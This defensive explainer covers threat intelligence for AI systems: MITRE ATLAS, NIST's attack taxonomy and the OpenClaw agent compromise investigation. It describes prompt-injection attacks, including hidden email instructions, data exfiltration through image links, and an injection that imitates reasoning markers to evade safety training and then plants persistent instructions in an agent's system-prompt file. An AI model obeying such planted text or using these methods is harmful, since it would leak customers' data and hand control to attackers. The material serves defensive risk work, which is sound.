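# Threat intelligence for AI systems: how lists of attacks are kept current and used in managing risk

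## What AI threat intelligence is and how it informs risk decisions

Threat intelligence is collected and assessed information about who attacks computer systems, how, and with what effect. Organisations use it to decide on their defences. The practice began with networks, servers and ordinary software. AI threat intelligence extends it to attacks on AI models, their training data, and the material they process in use.

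The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes threat information from threat intelligence. Its glossary entry *threat information* defines the term as anything related to a threat that might help an organisation protect itself or detect an attacker, such as a security alert. Its entry *threat intelligence* applies once somebody has analysed or enriched that information "to provide the necessary context for decision-making processes". *Cyber threat intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, classes a list of malicious internet addresses as data, while intelligence is an assessment of which adversary is likely to attack, with which techniques, and what that means for the defender's priorities.

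An example helps explain the other basic terms. A mail-order company uses a large language model, rented from a supplier, as a support assistant. The assistant reads each customer's email, looks up the order in the customer database, and writes and sends a reply. Before email reaches the assistant, a smaller model, called a classifier, separates spam from real requests. The company trained the classifier on its own past mail and retrains it regularly.

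One threat to this company is that somebody emails the assistant hidden instructions to send back other customers' addresses. The vulnerability is the weakness the attacker would exploit. Here, the language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should answer from commands it should obey, and the company has given it access to the whole database. Risk is the likelihood of a harmful event combined with the size of its harm, so the same email poses little risk to a firm whose assistant can access only the opening hours. A control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a risk, such as a limit on which records the assistant can open. Risk treatment is the decision to reduce, avoid, transfer or accept a risk. The company learns from threat intelligence whether anyone has attacked a comparable system this way, what the attacker needed and which defences held, and it uses this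 information to estimate the risk.

### Five attacks and the parts of the system they hit

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into a chat window, and indirect when it is in material that the model reads. For example, an attacker might email the mail-order company about a late parcel and include, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to append fifty delivery addresses to the reply. The attack enters through the model's input and changes how the model behaves in operation. According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, part of an open guide by a community of security practitioners, this kind of leak can happen only when the attacker's text reaches the model, the model has access to sensitive data, and the model can send data out. It can do so inconspicuously, for example by including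 in its reply a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the stolen data written into the link. The data leaves as soon as a mail program loads the image.

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that a model later trained on it misbehaves. The company's spam classifier learns from incoming mail, so anyone can add to its training data by sending mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a 2008 demonstration in which researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate emails. A filter that trained on this spam began to reject legitimate mail.

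Model extraction is copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it. The attacker collects the model's inputs and outputs and trains a new model on the pairs, according to an early version of OWASP's guide. The attack compromises the model's confidentiality, so in the example the supplier of the language model would bear most of the loss. Attackers can also use the copy to test, unobserved, the inputs they plan to send to the original. A thief can also take a model by breaking into the live system or the developers' environment. OWASP lists those routes separately because each calls for different controls.

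Evasion is altering an input so that a model misclassifies it. For example, a fraudster might word an email to get it past a company's spam classifier. This causes one wrong decision without changing the classifier or its training data. Much of the research concerns mathematically optimised changes to images, often too small for a person to notice, but attackers in the field have used simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The analysts found 100 that somebody had altered to deceive the detector, by means such as cropping, masking or blurring an image.

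Model inversion, which NIST calls data reconstruction, recovers part of the training data from a model's answers. The attacker repeatedly varies the input, keeps the changes that raise the model's confidence, and ends up with something close to a training example. This loss of confidentiality would matter to the mail-order company if the emails used to train its classifier mentioned customers' illnesses or debts. Even then, the attack would be much harder because an outsider sees only whether a reply arrives, not a confidence score. If the training data is harmless, the company can ignore model inversion. OWASP's guide mentions many organisations that defend against threats of this sort that do not matter to them.

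### Why conventional lists miss them

Conventional vulnerability lists tie each flaw to a product. One of these is CVE, the public numbering system for known vulnerabilities, which suits attacks on AI poorly. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a review from the telecoms company Orange, found no widely accepted standard for categorising the weaknesses of AI.

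A flaw in an AI system may lie in behaviour the model learned rather than in a faulty line of code. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the command. Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, points out that prompt injection exploits a language model's intended function, which is to act on ordinary language. The model receives instructions and content in the same stream of words. Cheah thinks a complete fix is unlikely and expects defenders to offer statistical assurances at best.

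Cheah's piece is an opinion article, but Vassilev and colleagues come to a similar view of the whole field. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and many later fail. One team designed new attacks against 13 published defences against evasion and got round all of them. Another bypassed ten methods that only try to detect manipulated inputs. A company that waits for a patch, as it would with ordinary software, may therefore never get a lasting fix. Its supplier can retrain the model so that a known injection succeeds less often, but the attack may work again if it is reworded.

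The attacker may also use the service as a customer does. Vassilev and colleagues consider attacks most practical when the attacker knows nothing about the system's internals and works through its normal interfaces. Recent evasion methods of this type typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who emails hidden instructions to the mail-order company leaves no intrusion for the security team to detect.

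Conventional indicators still catch some attacks on AI. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce the digital fingerprints of malicious model files that investigators found on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A scanner can look for these fingerprints as it does for any malware. An injected instruction has no such fingerprint because the attacker can reword it at will, so a useful entry about it has to describe the technique and the conditions under which it works.

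### Where the information comes from

Research is the largest source of material, and often the earliest. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning published between 2021 and July 2024. Most of these show what an attacker could do under conditions the experimenters chose.

Incident collections record real events, but they mix attacks with accidents. The AI Incident Database, a community project, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to Krawczyk and colleagues, including one in which an autonomous car killed a pedestrian. Contributors can classify an attacker's intent, but they mostly leave the optional fields empty. Vulnerability reports specific to AI are scarcer. On the public site of the AI Vulnerability Database, Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports of concrete cases. One of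 the two reports from 2025 describes a model that judged the mood of a neutral sentence differently depending on the country it named, a bias that involved no attacker.

Providers' own logs contain evidence that outsiders never see, especially evidence of model extraction. PC Gamer's *Google has published a list of ways AI is currently being used* describes a case, disclosed by Google, in which someone sent its Gemini model over 100,000 prompts to imitate the model's reasoning. Google advises other companies that sell access to models to watch their logs for such patterns, according to SecurityBrief UK. Finally, authorities publish taxonomies, guidance and warnings. Some of this material deals with attacks only indirectly. For example, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, issues guidelines on AI security but keeps no list of AI vulnerabilities.

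Most of the content in the reports that AI laboratories publish as "AI threat intelligence" concerns the misuse of AI to attack other targets, not attacks on AI systems themselves. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a NIST draft, separates the two problems. It covers the protection of AI systems under "Secure", defence against AI-enabled attacks under "Thwart", and the use of AI in cyber defence under "Defend".

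Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, from influence operations to conventional weapons, and only one of them, distillation, is an attack on the company's models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, a standard method that is called model extraction when done without permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) consists of case studies of misuse. Google (2026) reported in February that it had seen frequent model extraction by private companies, but no direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled, patient attackers that often work for states. This offers the mail-order company little reassurance, because it is more likely to be attacked by an ordinary fraudster with an email account than by a foreign intelligence service.

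Reports on AI misuse occasionally describe incidents that belong on a list of attacks on AI systems. Anthropic mentions opportunistic hackers who try prompt injection on deployments of two AI tools, LiteLLM and OpenClaw, and an intruder who used a stolen key to an AI account to attack further victims for about three weeks. Threat intelligence teams can also learn from their records as a laboratory does. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and adjusted its automatic detection based on what it found.

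### From report to review

An organisation uses threat intelligence in a repeating cycle. It collects reports, judges the evidence, records the threat, assesses its own exposure, chooses a control, tests it and reviews the record. Suppose researchers publish a demonstration showing that a single email made another firm's assistant leak customer data. The mail-order company's security officer finds it in a threat catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS, a public list of attacks kept by an outside body.

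The officer first asks whether the attack worked in a laboratory, on a commercial product, or against a real victim, and what the attacker had to know. The spam-filter poisoning of 2008 required knowledge of the training algorithm and the training data, which a stranger would not have. The new attack requires only an email address, so it deserves more weight, even if no criminal has used it yet.

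The company then adds the threat to its threat register, a list of the threats that apply to its systems and the parts each one affects. OWASP recommends a similar register for risks, with the severity, planned treatment, owner and status of each. Recording the evidence and its date also helps, because a later report may change these entries.

The next step is to assess exposure. Indirect prompt injection applies in principle to any system that puts untrusted text in front of a language model. But in OWASP's example, the threat is only theoretical if the organisation's sole concern is a data leak and the system has no way to send data to an attacker. The mail-order company's assistant answers emails, so it could send data to an attacker. OWASP also lists factors for judging likelihood, including the attacker's access, motive and means, the risk of getting caught, and records of earlier attempts.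 In this case, anyone can email the assistant, and attackers have a motive because customer data can be sold.

Letting the assistant reply only to the sender would not help, because the sender is the attacker. Filters that look for suspicious instructions help somewhat, but OWASP advises organisations to assume that some injections will get through and to limit what a manipulated model can do. The company therefore changes the database permissions so that, while the assistant handles an email, it can open only the records of the customer who sent it. That reduces the risk. The company could also avoid the risk by taking the assistant out of service, transfer part of it through insurance, or accept it if the data were trivial.

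Then the company tests the control with its own hostile emails. Public collections of injection prompts vary in quality. Krawczyk and colleagues report that the security firm HiddenLayer graded eleven and recommended four. One of those it rejected has 602,000 samples, but they are unlabelled and cover a narrow range of attacks. The testers also need to try to bypass the specific control they are testing, as the researchers who defeated the 13 defences did. OWASP advises recording the model version and configuration with every result, since a change to either can make the result worthless.

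For the same reason, the entry needs review at regular intervals and whenever the system changes. Suppose the company later lets its assistant search old emails for answers to new questions. A message that an attacker sent in March can then turn up in the model's input in June, while the assistant has another customer's records open. The permissions that held in the first test no longer suffice, because the reply goes to the right customer but an image link in it could carry that customer's address to the attacker. The security officer reopens the entry, and the company starts stripping external images and links from everything the assistant sends.

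## MITRE ATLAS: a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems

MITRE ATLAS is a free online catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. Its publisher, MITRE, is an American non-profit that runs research centres and the CVE list for the US government.

### How the catalogue is built

ATLAS groups attacks by tactics, the goals an attacker pursues during an attack, such as Initial Access (getting into the system) and Exfiltration (getting data out). Each tactic has a column of techniques, the methods for achieving that goal, and some techniques divide into sub-techniques. LLM Prompt Injection, for instance, has direct, indirect and triggered forms. In the triggered form, the planted text does nothing until a particular event sets it off.

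MITRE also lists defences, which it calls mitigations. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes them as security concepts and classes of technology that can stop a technique from succeeding. Mitigations are more general than controls. AI Telemetry Logging, for example, recommends logging access to models, including queries, but a company still has to decide what to record and how long to keep it. MITRE links ATLAS threats to specific controls in a separate document, SAFE-AI.

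Each case study describes a single attack and assigns a technique to each step. According to Colter and colleagues, the case studies draw on real attacks and on realistic exercises by red teams, testers who act as attackers. One of the real attacks, ShadowRay, hit users of Ray, a program that spreads AI workloads over many machines. Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not check whether the sender had permission. Security scans left this out because experts disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. For seven months, unknown attackers ran their own jobs on other people's machines, stole sensitive information and mined cryptocurrency. One estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion. A case study can record such an attack even if the disagreement is unresolved.

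MITRE generates a single data file from all these entries, which security software can load directly. The project description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, also says that the website checks each case study users upload against a fixed format. This automatic check does not cover whether the account is true.

### Reading one entry

In an older copy of ATLAS at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, entries have an identifier, a tactic, a description and a web reference. Technique identifiers look like AML.T0001, and sub-technique identifiers add three digits, as in AML.T0016.000. One sub-technique of Create Proxy AI Model is Train Proxy via Replication, which describes a form of model extraction. Its tactic is AI Attack Staging, which covers an attacker's preparations for the main attack. MISP, an open-source project for exchanging threat data,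 keeps a copy of the entry's text.

The description begins with the attacker's goal, which is to replicate a private model. A provider that lets anyone download its model's parameters can tell from this goal that the attack does not apply to that model.

The attacker repeatedly queries the model through its inference API, the interface customers use to submit inputs and receive outputs, and collects the answers in a dataset. The entry links to a separate technique, AML.T0040, for gaining access to that interface. The attack requires this access, so a defender needs to check who has it, which in a public service includes every customer.

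The attacker then trains a separate model offline, using the collected answers as labels, the outputs treated as correct during training. The provider cannot observe this training, so its logs record only the queries.

According to the end of the entry, attackers want an accurate replica because it helps them craft adversarial data (linked as AML.T0043), which are inputs designed to fool the original model. The entry thus treats the copy mainly as a tool for further attacks. A supplier of a commercial model may worry more about losing the model itself, which is covered under a different technique, Exfiltration via AI Inference API. The same queries can fall under either technique, depending on what the attacker wants, so a company that checks only one may underestimate its exposure.

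Since October 2021, technique pages have also shown examples from case studies (MITRE, 2021), so readers can compare the general description with what an attacker or tester did in a particular case.

### ATLAS and ATT&CK

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional intrusions into company networks, phones and industrial control systems. An early version appeared in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. When the ATLAS website opened in June 2021, 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK, according to MITRE's release note (2021). The other two covered gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

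Because the two catalogues share a design, a security team can use both to describe one attack. If an intruder steals an employee's password, logs in to a file server and tampers with the training data there, ATT&CK covers the first two steps and ATLAS covers the third. Colter and colleagues report that MITRE updates ATLAS whenever it releases a new version of ATT&CK, and that users can view the combined data in one tool.

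Explicit links between individual ATT&CK and ATLAS techniques are less common. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026), a study of attacks on the health sector, examined 333 ATT&CK techniques and found that MITRE had published cross-references to ATLAS for 33 of them. The researchers matched the other 300 to ATLAS only at the level of tactics, and label these matches as their own inferences. A hospital that already tracks its defences in ATT&CK terms would have to do much of the matching to ATLAS itself.

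ATT&CK also contains much more about attackers and detection than ATLAS. Version 20, dated 13 October in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), profiles 178 groups that attack company networks and offers 703 detection strategies for that domain alone. The description of the ATLAS data file lists tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies, but no attacker profiles or detection strategies. A provider can learn from ATLAS how an attack works and what might prevent it, but usually needs other sources to find out who is behind such attacks or what they look like in its logs.

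The division between ATLAS and ATT&CK is also changing. Version 20 of ATT&CK added techniques that focus on AI or use it, and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A provider that follows only ATLAS may now miss AI-related entries in ATT&CK.

### Three levels of evidence

For its first four years, ATLAS had no separate field to show whether a technique had worked only in a laboratory or had already caused losses, so readers had to work this out from the case studies. Version 5.0.0 added "technique maturity", the level of evidence behind a technique's use (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). A technique is Feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and Realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

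Some reported attacks on AI systems are demonstrations by researchers, while others are real crimes. Colter and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer hid ransomware inside ResNet18, an open-source image recognition model, so that the ransomware ran automatically. MITRE Engenuity (2024), a foundation linked to MITRE, presents a case in which fraudsters got past a face recognition check, sent false invoices and stole $77 million from the Shanghai tax authority. If a company uses both kinds of model but has time to examine only one of these threats this month, the fraud is the better place to start because criminals have already carried it out.

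The levels are a poor substitute for an estimate of likelihood, though. A single incident makes a technique Realized, and the label stays the same whether criminals then use it every day or never again. The label also applies to the technique in general, not to a particular system. Exfiltration through an agent's tools may have happened elsewhere, but an assistant that has no tools and cannot send messages is not exposed to it.

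A low rating can also be misleading, because an attack moves up a level only when somebody discovers and publicizes it, and some attacks, such as model extraction, leave evidence only the victim can see. A security officer can reasonably use the rating to decide what to investigate first, but should estimate the likelihood of an attack from the company's own exposure.

When MITRE introduced the maturity field, it did not say how many techniques had each rating. The ratings are in its data file, however, and a newer filter on the website lets users display techniques by maturity. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, present the filter as a way to separate emerging threats from mature ones.

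### Growth since 2021

ATLAS launched with 30 techniques and 13 case studies. Version 5.0.0, in September 2025, had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. Release 2026.05, which MITRE (2026) dated 27 May, had 101 techniques. MITRE added 35 techniques in about eight months, almost as many as the 36 it had added in the previous four years.

The figures for the releases in between are less certain because secondary pages disagree. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide, cites MITRE's changelog for a count of 84 techniques in version 5.1.0 (November 2025). An unsigned reference page, *MITRE ATLAS*, gives the same totals for version 5.4.0. Vectra AI mentions further additions in that version, so the reference page has probably attached old numbers to a new release. ThreatConnect's *CAL Release Notes* give 97 techniques for version 5.5.0 but say only 12 were added since version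 4.9.1, which is inconsistent with MITRE's own count of 66 at version 5.0.0.

| Release | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 | MITRE |
| 2.2.0 | October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 | MITRE |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 | MITRE |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 | Vectra AI |
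| 5.5.0 | 2026 | 16 | 97 | 58 | – | ThreatConnect |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | 101 | – | – | MITRE |

Many recent additions to ATLAS concern AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. MITRE developed the agent techniques in version 5.0.0 with Zenity, a company that sells security for such agents. MITRE dates the release to September 2025, and Vectra AI dates it to October. The release added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. One, AI Agent Context Poisoning, covers planting text in an agent's long-term memory or in a single conversation to influence its later behaviour. Others cover changing an agent's configuration, finding out which tools it has, stealing the passwords it stores, and using its tools to send data out.

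Reading the new entries would have given an officer reason to ask about stored text before the mail-order company let its assistant search old emails.

Updates also change existing entries. In the same release, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation, so a company with the old name in its threat register would have to correct the entry.

A second source of growth is Secure AI, a programme MITRE started in June 2024 with more than 15 organisations. It belongs to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research body whose members include banks, a hospital operator, software companies and security vendors. Its first results included ShadowRay and two techniques about hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. In Discover LLM Hallucinations, an attacker looks for things that appear in a model's output but don't exist,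 such as a software package. In Publish Hallucinated Entities, the attacker creates a malicious package under that name and waits for somebody to install it based on the model's output.

By the end of the latest phase, in April 2026, Cunningham and Dotter counted more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over ten mitigations and over 20 case studies from the programme. The participants had also simplified the process for proposing entries and moved ATLAS to monthly releases. Some of the growth since 2025 therefore reflects more people working on the catalogue, so the totals don't reliably measure how fast attackers invent methods. A provider that reviews its register once a year now misses about a dozen releases between reviews.

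### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act on a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. Users reach it through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and extend it with "skills", add-on packages that other people share in an online registry. In its *OpenClaw Investigation* of 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) examined four incidents dated between 25 January and 3 February.

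In the first, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The agent's configuration file contained credentials for other applications. By typing instructions into the chat window, the researcher also got the agent to run its skills and gained full administrator rights inside the agent's container, the isolated environment where it ran.

In the second incident, a proof of concept, researchers uploaded a skill with a hidden malicious prompt. Anyone who ran the skill gave the attacker a way to execute code on their computer and steal data. The researchers also exploited weaknesses in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour.

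The third attack required one click on a link. The attacker's web page then sent commands to the OpenClaw program on the victim's machine, turned off its confirmation prompts, and broke out of the isolated environment, all within milliseconds. Of the four incidents, this is the only one for which MITRE gives a CVE number, CVE-2026-25253. The conventional list could include the flaw because it was in particular versions of the software.

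The fourth came from HiddenLayer, whose researchers hid instructions in a web page. When OpenClaw read the page, it ran a script that added further instructions to the agent's configuration. From then on, the attacker could send the agent new commands from a remote server.

MITRE split each incident into steps and assigned each step a tactic and a technique. PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces ATLAS case studies, shows the result for the HiddenLayer attack. The agent first executes the injected text (Execution). The attacker imitates the markers around the model's internal reasoning to get past its safety training (Defense Evasion). The script then adds a prompt to a file that OpenClaw reads into its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation. This change remains after the visit to the web page ends (Persistence). When the victim later greets the agent, the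 greeting triggers the planted instructions. Finally, the attacker directs the compromised agent from outside (Command and Control).

Splitting the attack up like this shows where a defender could have interrupted it. A filter might have caught the text on the web page. If the filter failed, write protection on the configuration file could still have prevented the lasting takeover.

MITRE then combined the four incidents in one graph and looked for recurring steps. The most common were direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) calls the steps that attackers rely on "chokepoints". A control at one of these steps can block several routes. For example, one mitigation MITRE suggests is to restrict an agent's use of tools when the agent is working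 with untrusted data. The mail-order company's limit on database access applies the same idea.

However, there is little evidence of what attackers are likely to do. Researchers found or staged all four incidents, and the report does not attribute any of them to a criminal. The recurring steps therefore show what worked for a few specialists over ten days. MITRE suggests using maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood, which goes further than its own definition of the field as a level of evidence.

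The report's main table contains 14 techniques and sub-techniques, counting the variants of prompt injection and context poisoning together. MITRE rated three as Realized, 11 as Demonstrated and none as Feasible. Two of the Realized entries concern compromised components from outside suppliers, and the third is exfiltration through an agent's tools. Prompt injection is rated only Demonstrated, although it was among the most common steps in the investigation. The table is a poor sample of the whole catalogue because MITRE selected the entries for their relevance to one product.

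MITRE reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but did not mark them in the table. At least six of the 14 entries were already in ATLAS by September 2025. Five of these came with the Zenity release, including AI Agent Context Poisoning and Modify AI Agent Configuration. Of the other entries, Drive-by Compromise, Malicious Link and Escape to Host have long had counterparts in ATT&CK. The word "unique" is also hard to reconcile with MITRE's statement that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. OpenClaw's novelty seems to have been mostly the combination of known methods with an agent that held broad permissions.

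All four incidents entered the catalogue as case studies, numbered AML.CS0048 to AML.CS0051. OpenClaw's community also maintains a draft, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, that applies the catalogue to the parts of the product, including the agent, the gateway that handles authentication, the chat connections and the marketplace for skills. Readers can report new threats, attack chains and mitigations. The draft serves the same purpose as the mail-order company's register, but it is public and meant for everyone who runs the software.

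### Who contributes, and what is missing

Several organisations that help write ATLAS sell protection against the attacks it lists. Zenity, which sells security for agents, helped write the agent techniques. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI models, took part in the first phase of Secure AI and supplied one of the four OpenClaw incidents. A public entry can make a threat look more urgent to potential customers, and a Demonstrated rating may rest on a vendor's demonstration.

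These contributions are still worth accepting. Security firms examine attacks for a living and often see them first. Secure AI's members also include buyers of security products, such as JPMorganChase and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, which have no obvious interest in exaggerating a threat. Case studies also describe the steps of an attack, so other specialists can try to reproduce it. The commercial interest matters most when an entry comes from a single vendor and has no independent confirmation.

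Agreement between public lists is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because some of the same people work on several of them. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the programme of a workshop on AI incidents, describes Kyriakos Lambros as Zenity's director of AI standards, a co-lead of OWASP's top ten list for language models and an author of OWASP's AI guide. If ATLAS and OWASP both list an agent threat, a security officer should check whether the two entries come from the same research.

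Coverage of agents remains incomplete, even after the additions of 2025 and 2026. MITRE's table listed the mitigations for three of the OpenClaw techniques (Malicious Link, Escape to Host and Modify AI Agent Configuration) as "Still Under Investigation". The last of these was among the most frequent steps in the four incidents, so the report gave no mitigations for one of the chokepoints it had identified.

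Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a NIST request for information about agent security. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, called for an extension of ATLAS and an AI vulnerability database similar to CVE. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm while acting within its permissions. ATLAS has a similar limitation because it describes what adversaries do. It does not cover an agent that deletes a customer database by mistake, with no attacker involved.

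The largest gap in ATLAS for risk assessment is the lack of data on how often attacks happen. ATLAS contains dozens of case studies, but nobody knows how many comparable attacks went unreported or how many systems faced the same attack without harm. The mail-order company therefore cannot use the number of case studies on prompt injection to calculate its chance of suffering such an attack next year.

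### MITRE's incident sharing scheme

MITRE has tried to get better data from companies that have been attacked. In October 2024 it announced AI Incident Sharing, a website where anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system (MITRE, 2024). MITRE removes identifying details and passes the information to a closed group of trusted contributors. It runs a similar scheme in aviation, where it collects safety data to identify hazards before they cause accidents.

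A report covers the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident. Colter and colleagues based the format on STIX 2.1, an established standard for exchanging threat information, so that security teams can process the reports with tools they already have.

Access to the data depends on contributing. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) says that organisations receive membership in exchange for submitting an incident, but MITRE itself promises only to consider the submitter's organisation for membership. The rule gives companies a reason to report incidents they would rather keep quiet, and it discourages those who want to read without contributing. But it does little for small providers that have not yet noticed an attack. They may need warnings from others the most, and the announcement mentions no other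 way to join.

There is little public evidence of how much companies use the scheme. Cunningham and Dotter did not mention it when they reviewed Secure AI's achievements in May 2026. They reported more than 20 new case studies but did not say whether any began as confidential reports. The four OpenClaw incidents came from researchers, although MITRE invited readers to submit ongoing incidents in its report on them. Confidentiality may partly explain the lack of information, but MITRE could publish the number of reports or members without identifying anyone.

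At the NIST workshop in May 2026, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University was due to present an analysis of how organisations document AI incidents. Turri found that current records rely on second-hand accounts and lack basic information about the systems involved. The recommendations included a federal database with mandatory disclosure, and confidential submission systems like the one MITRE had opened 19 months earlier.

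## The NIST taxonomy of attacks and its successive editions

NIST, which held that workshop, also maintains a classification of attacks on AI. MITRE's catalogue records individual techniques and incidents, while NIST sorts the research literature into broad classes of attack and reviews the known defences against each. The latest finished edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, dates from March 2025. It covers attacks like HiddenLayer's on OpenClaw through a web page, but leaves out those that resemble ordinary hacking, such as break-ins through control panels left open to the internet.

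### How the scheme classifies an attack

The taxonomy first separates predictive AI, such as the mail-order company's spam classifier, from generative AI, such as its support assistant. It then sorts attacks by whether they happen during training or after deployment.

The taxonomy next classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability attack makes the system slow or useless for others, an integrity attack makes it produce wrong or manipulated output, and a privacy attack extracts information. "Privacy" is broader here than in everyday use and includes model extraction. Generative AI has a fourth category, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a model's output.

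The remaining criteria are the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. An attacker on a generative system may control some training data, the model itself, the queries, or the documents and web pages the model reads while in use. NIST calls the last of these resource control. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model's design, while in a black-box attack they know almost nothing about either and use the normal interface.

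In the mail-order example, an attacker emails the company in March, and the assistant retrieves the email in June while answering another customer. The system is generative, and the attack happens after deployment. The goal is to obtain a customer's address, which makes it a privacy attack. The attacker needs no inside knowledge but has resource control, because the company stores the email where the assistant will read it. These features make the attack an indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015 in the index). A narrower entry, NISTAML.039, covers models that leak private information from sources they can access. NIST's example is a model in an email program that forwards messages to the attacker's inbox.

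If the stored email instead told the assistant to perform some endless task before every reply, the attacker's goal would be to disrupt availability. The index also lists indirect prompt injection under that goal, with the same number. ATLAS sometimes splits one attack into separate entries by the attacker's aim, so in a register that uses both lists, the entries will not always match one to one.

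Vassilev and colleagues call a prompt injection direct when the attacker is the system's primary user, and indirect when a third party plants the text. If a fraudster emails the assistant and receives fifty addresses in the reply, the injection is arguably both. The company should read both entries, because the defences differ. The ones listed for direct attacks include vetting and banning users, which does little against a stranger who can open a new email account. The ones for indirect attacks include splitting the work between models with different permissions.

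### From the 2019 draft to the 2025 edition

NIST's first attempt at a taxonomy was a draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (IR 8269). It arranged the field by attacks, defences and consequences. Its keywords include evasion, poisoning and "oracle" (attacks that query a model to learn about it), but not language models. NIST never finished this version. It withdrew the draft on 8 March 2023, according to a notice on the copy now online (NIST, 2019).

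A replacement draft came out the same day. Mitchell (2023) reported in *NIST opens lengthy comment period on developing AI security-related taxonomy and terminology* that the comment period would last almost seven months, until 30 September. NIST published the finished edition in January 2024 as AI 100-2 E2023.

In that edition, Vassilev and colleagues replaced the 2019 arrangement with the one described above, based on the type of learning, the life cycle and the attacker. They presented defences as advice attached to the attacks instead of as a branch of the taxonomy. They also extended the coverage to generative models and chatbots.

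By March 2025 the taxonomy indexed 23 numbered attacks, compared with 66 techniques in the September 2025 release of ATLAS. Predictive AI still took up more space than generative AI, at about 30 pages compared with 21. The section on agents was only two paragraphs long. In it, Vassilev and colleagues warned that attackers could hijack an agent to run code or steal data, and said that research on agent security was still in its early stages.

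### The November 2026 draft and "SI systems"

NIST published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and the defences against them. The draft has a separate index for agentic attacks, alongside the general one, and a new document number, SP 2400-102 E2026. Comments are open until 18 December 2026.

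"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

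NIST's draft does not appear to use the word in that sense. In the abstract, Vassilev and colleagues repeat sentences from the 2025 edition almost word for word but replace "AI systems" with "SI systems". A company should therefore not conclude that the draft applies only to some future technology. It should also search for both terms when looking for federal guidance, since Giella reports that some agencies still write "AI".

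| Edition | Draft published | Comments closed | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR 8269 | October 2019 | January 2020 | none; withdrawn March 2023 |
| AI 100-2 E2023 | March 2023 | September 2023 | January 2024 |
| AI 100-2 E2025 | – | – | March 2025 |
| SP 2400-102 E2026 | November 2026 | open until 18 December 2026 | – |

### How long an attack waits

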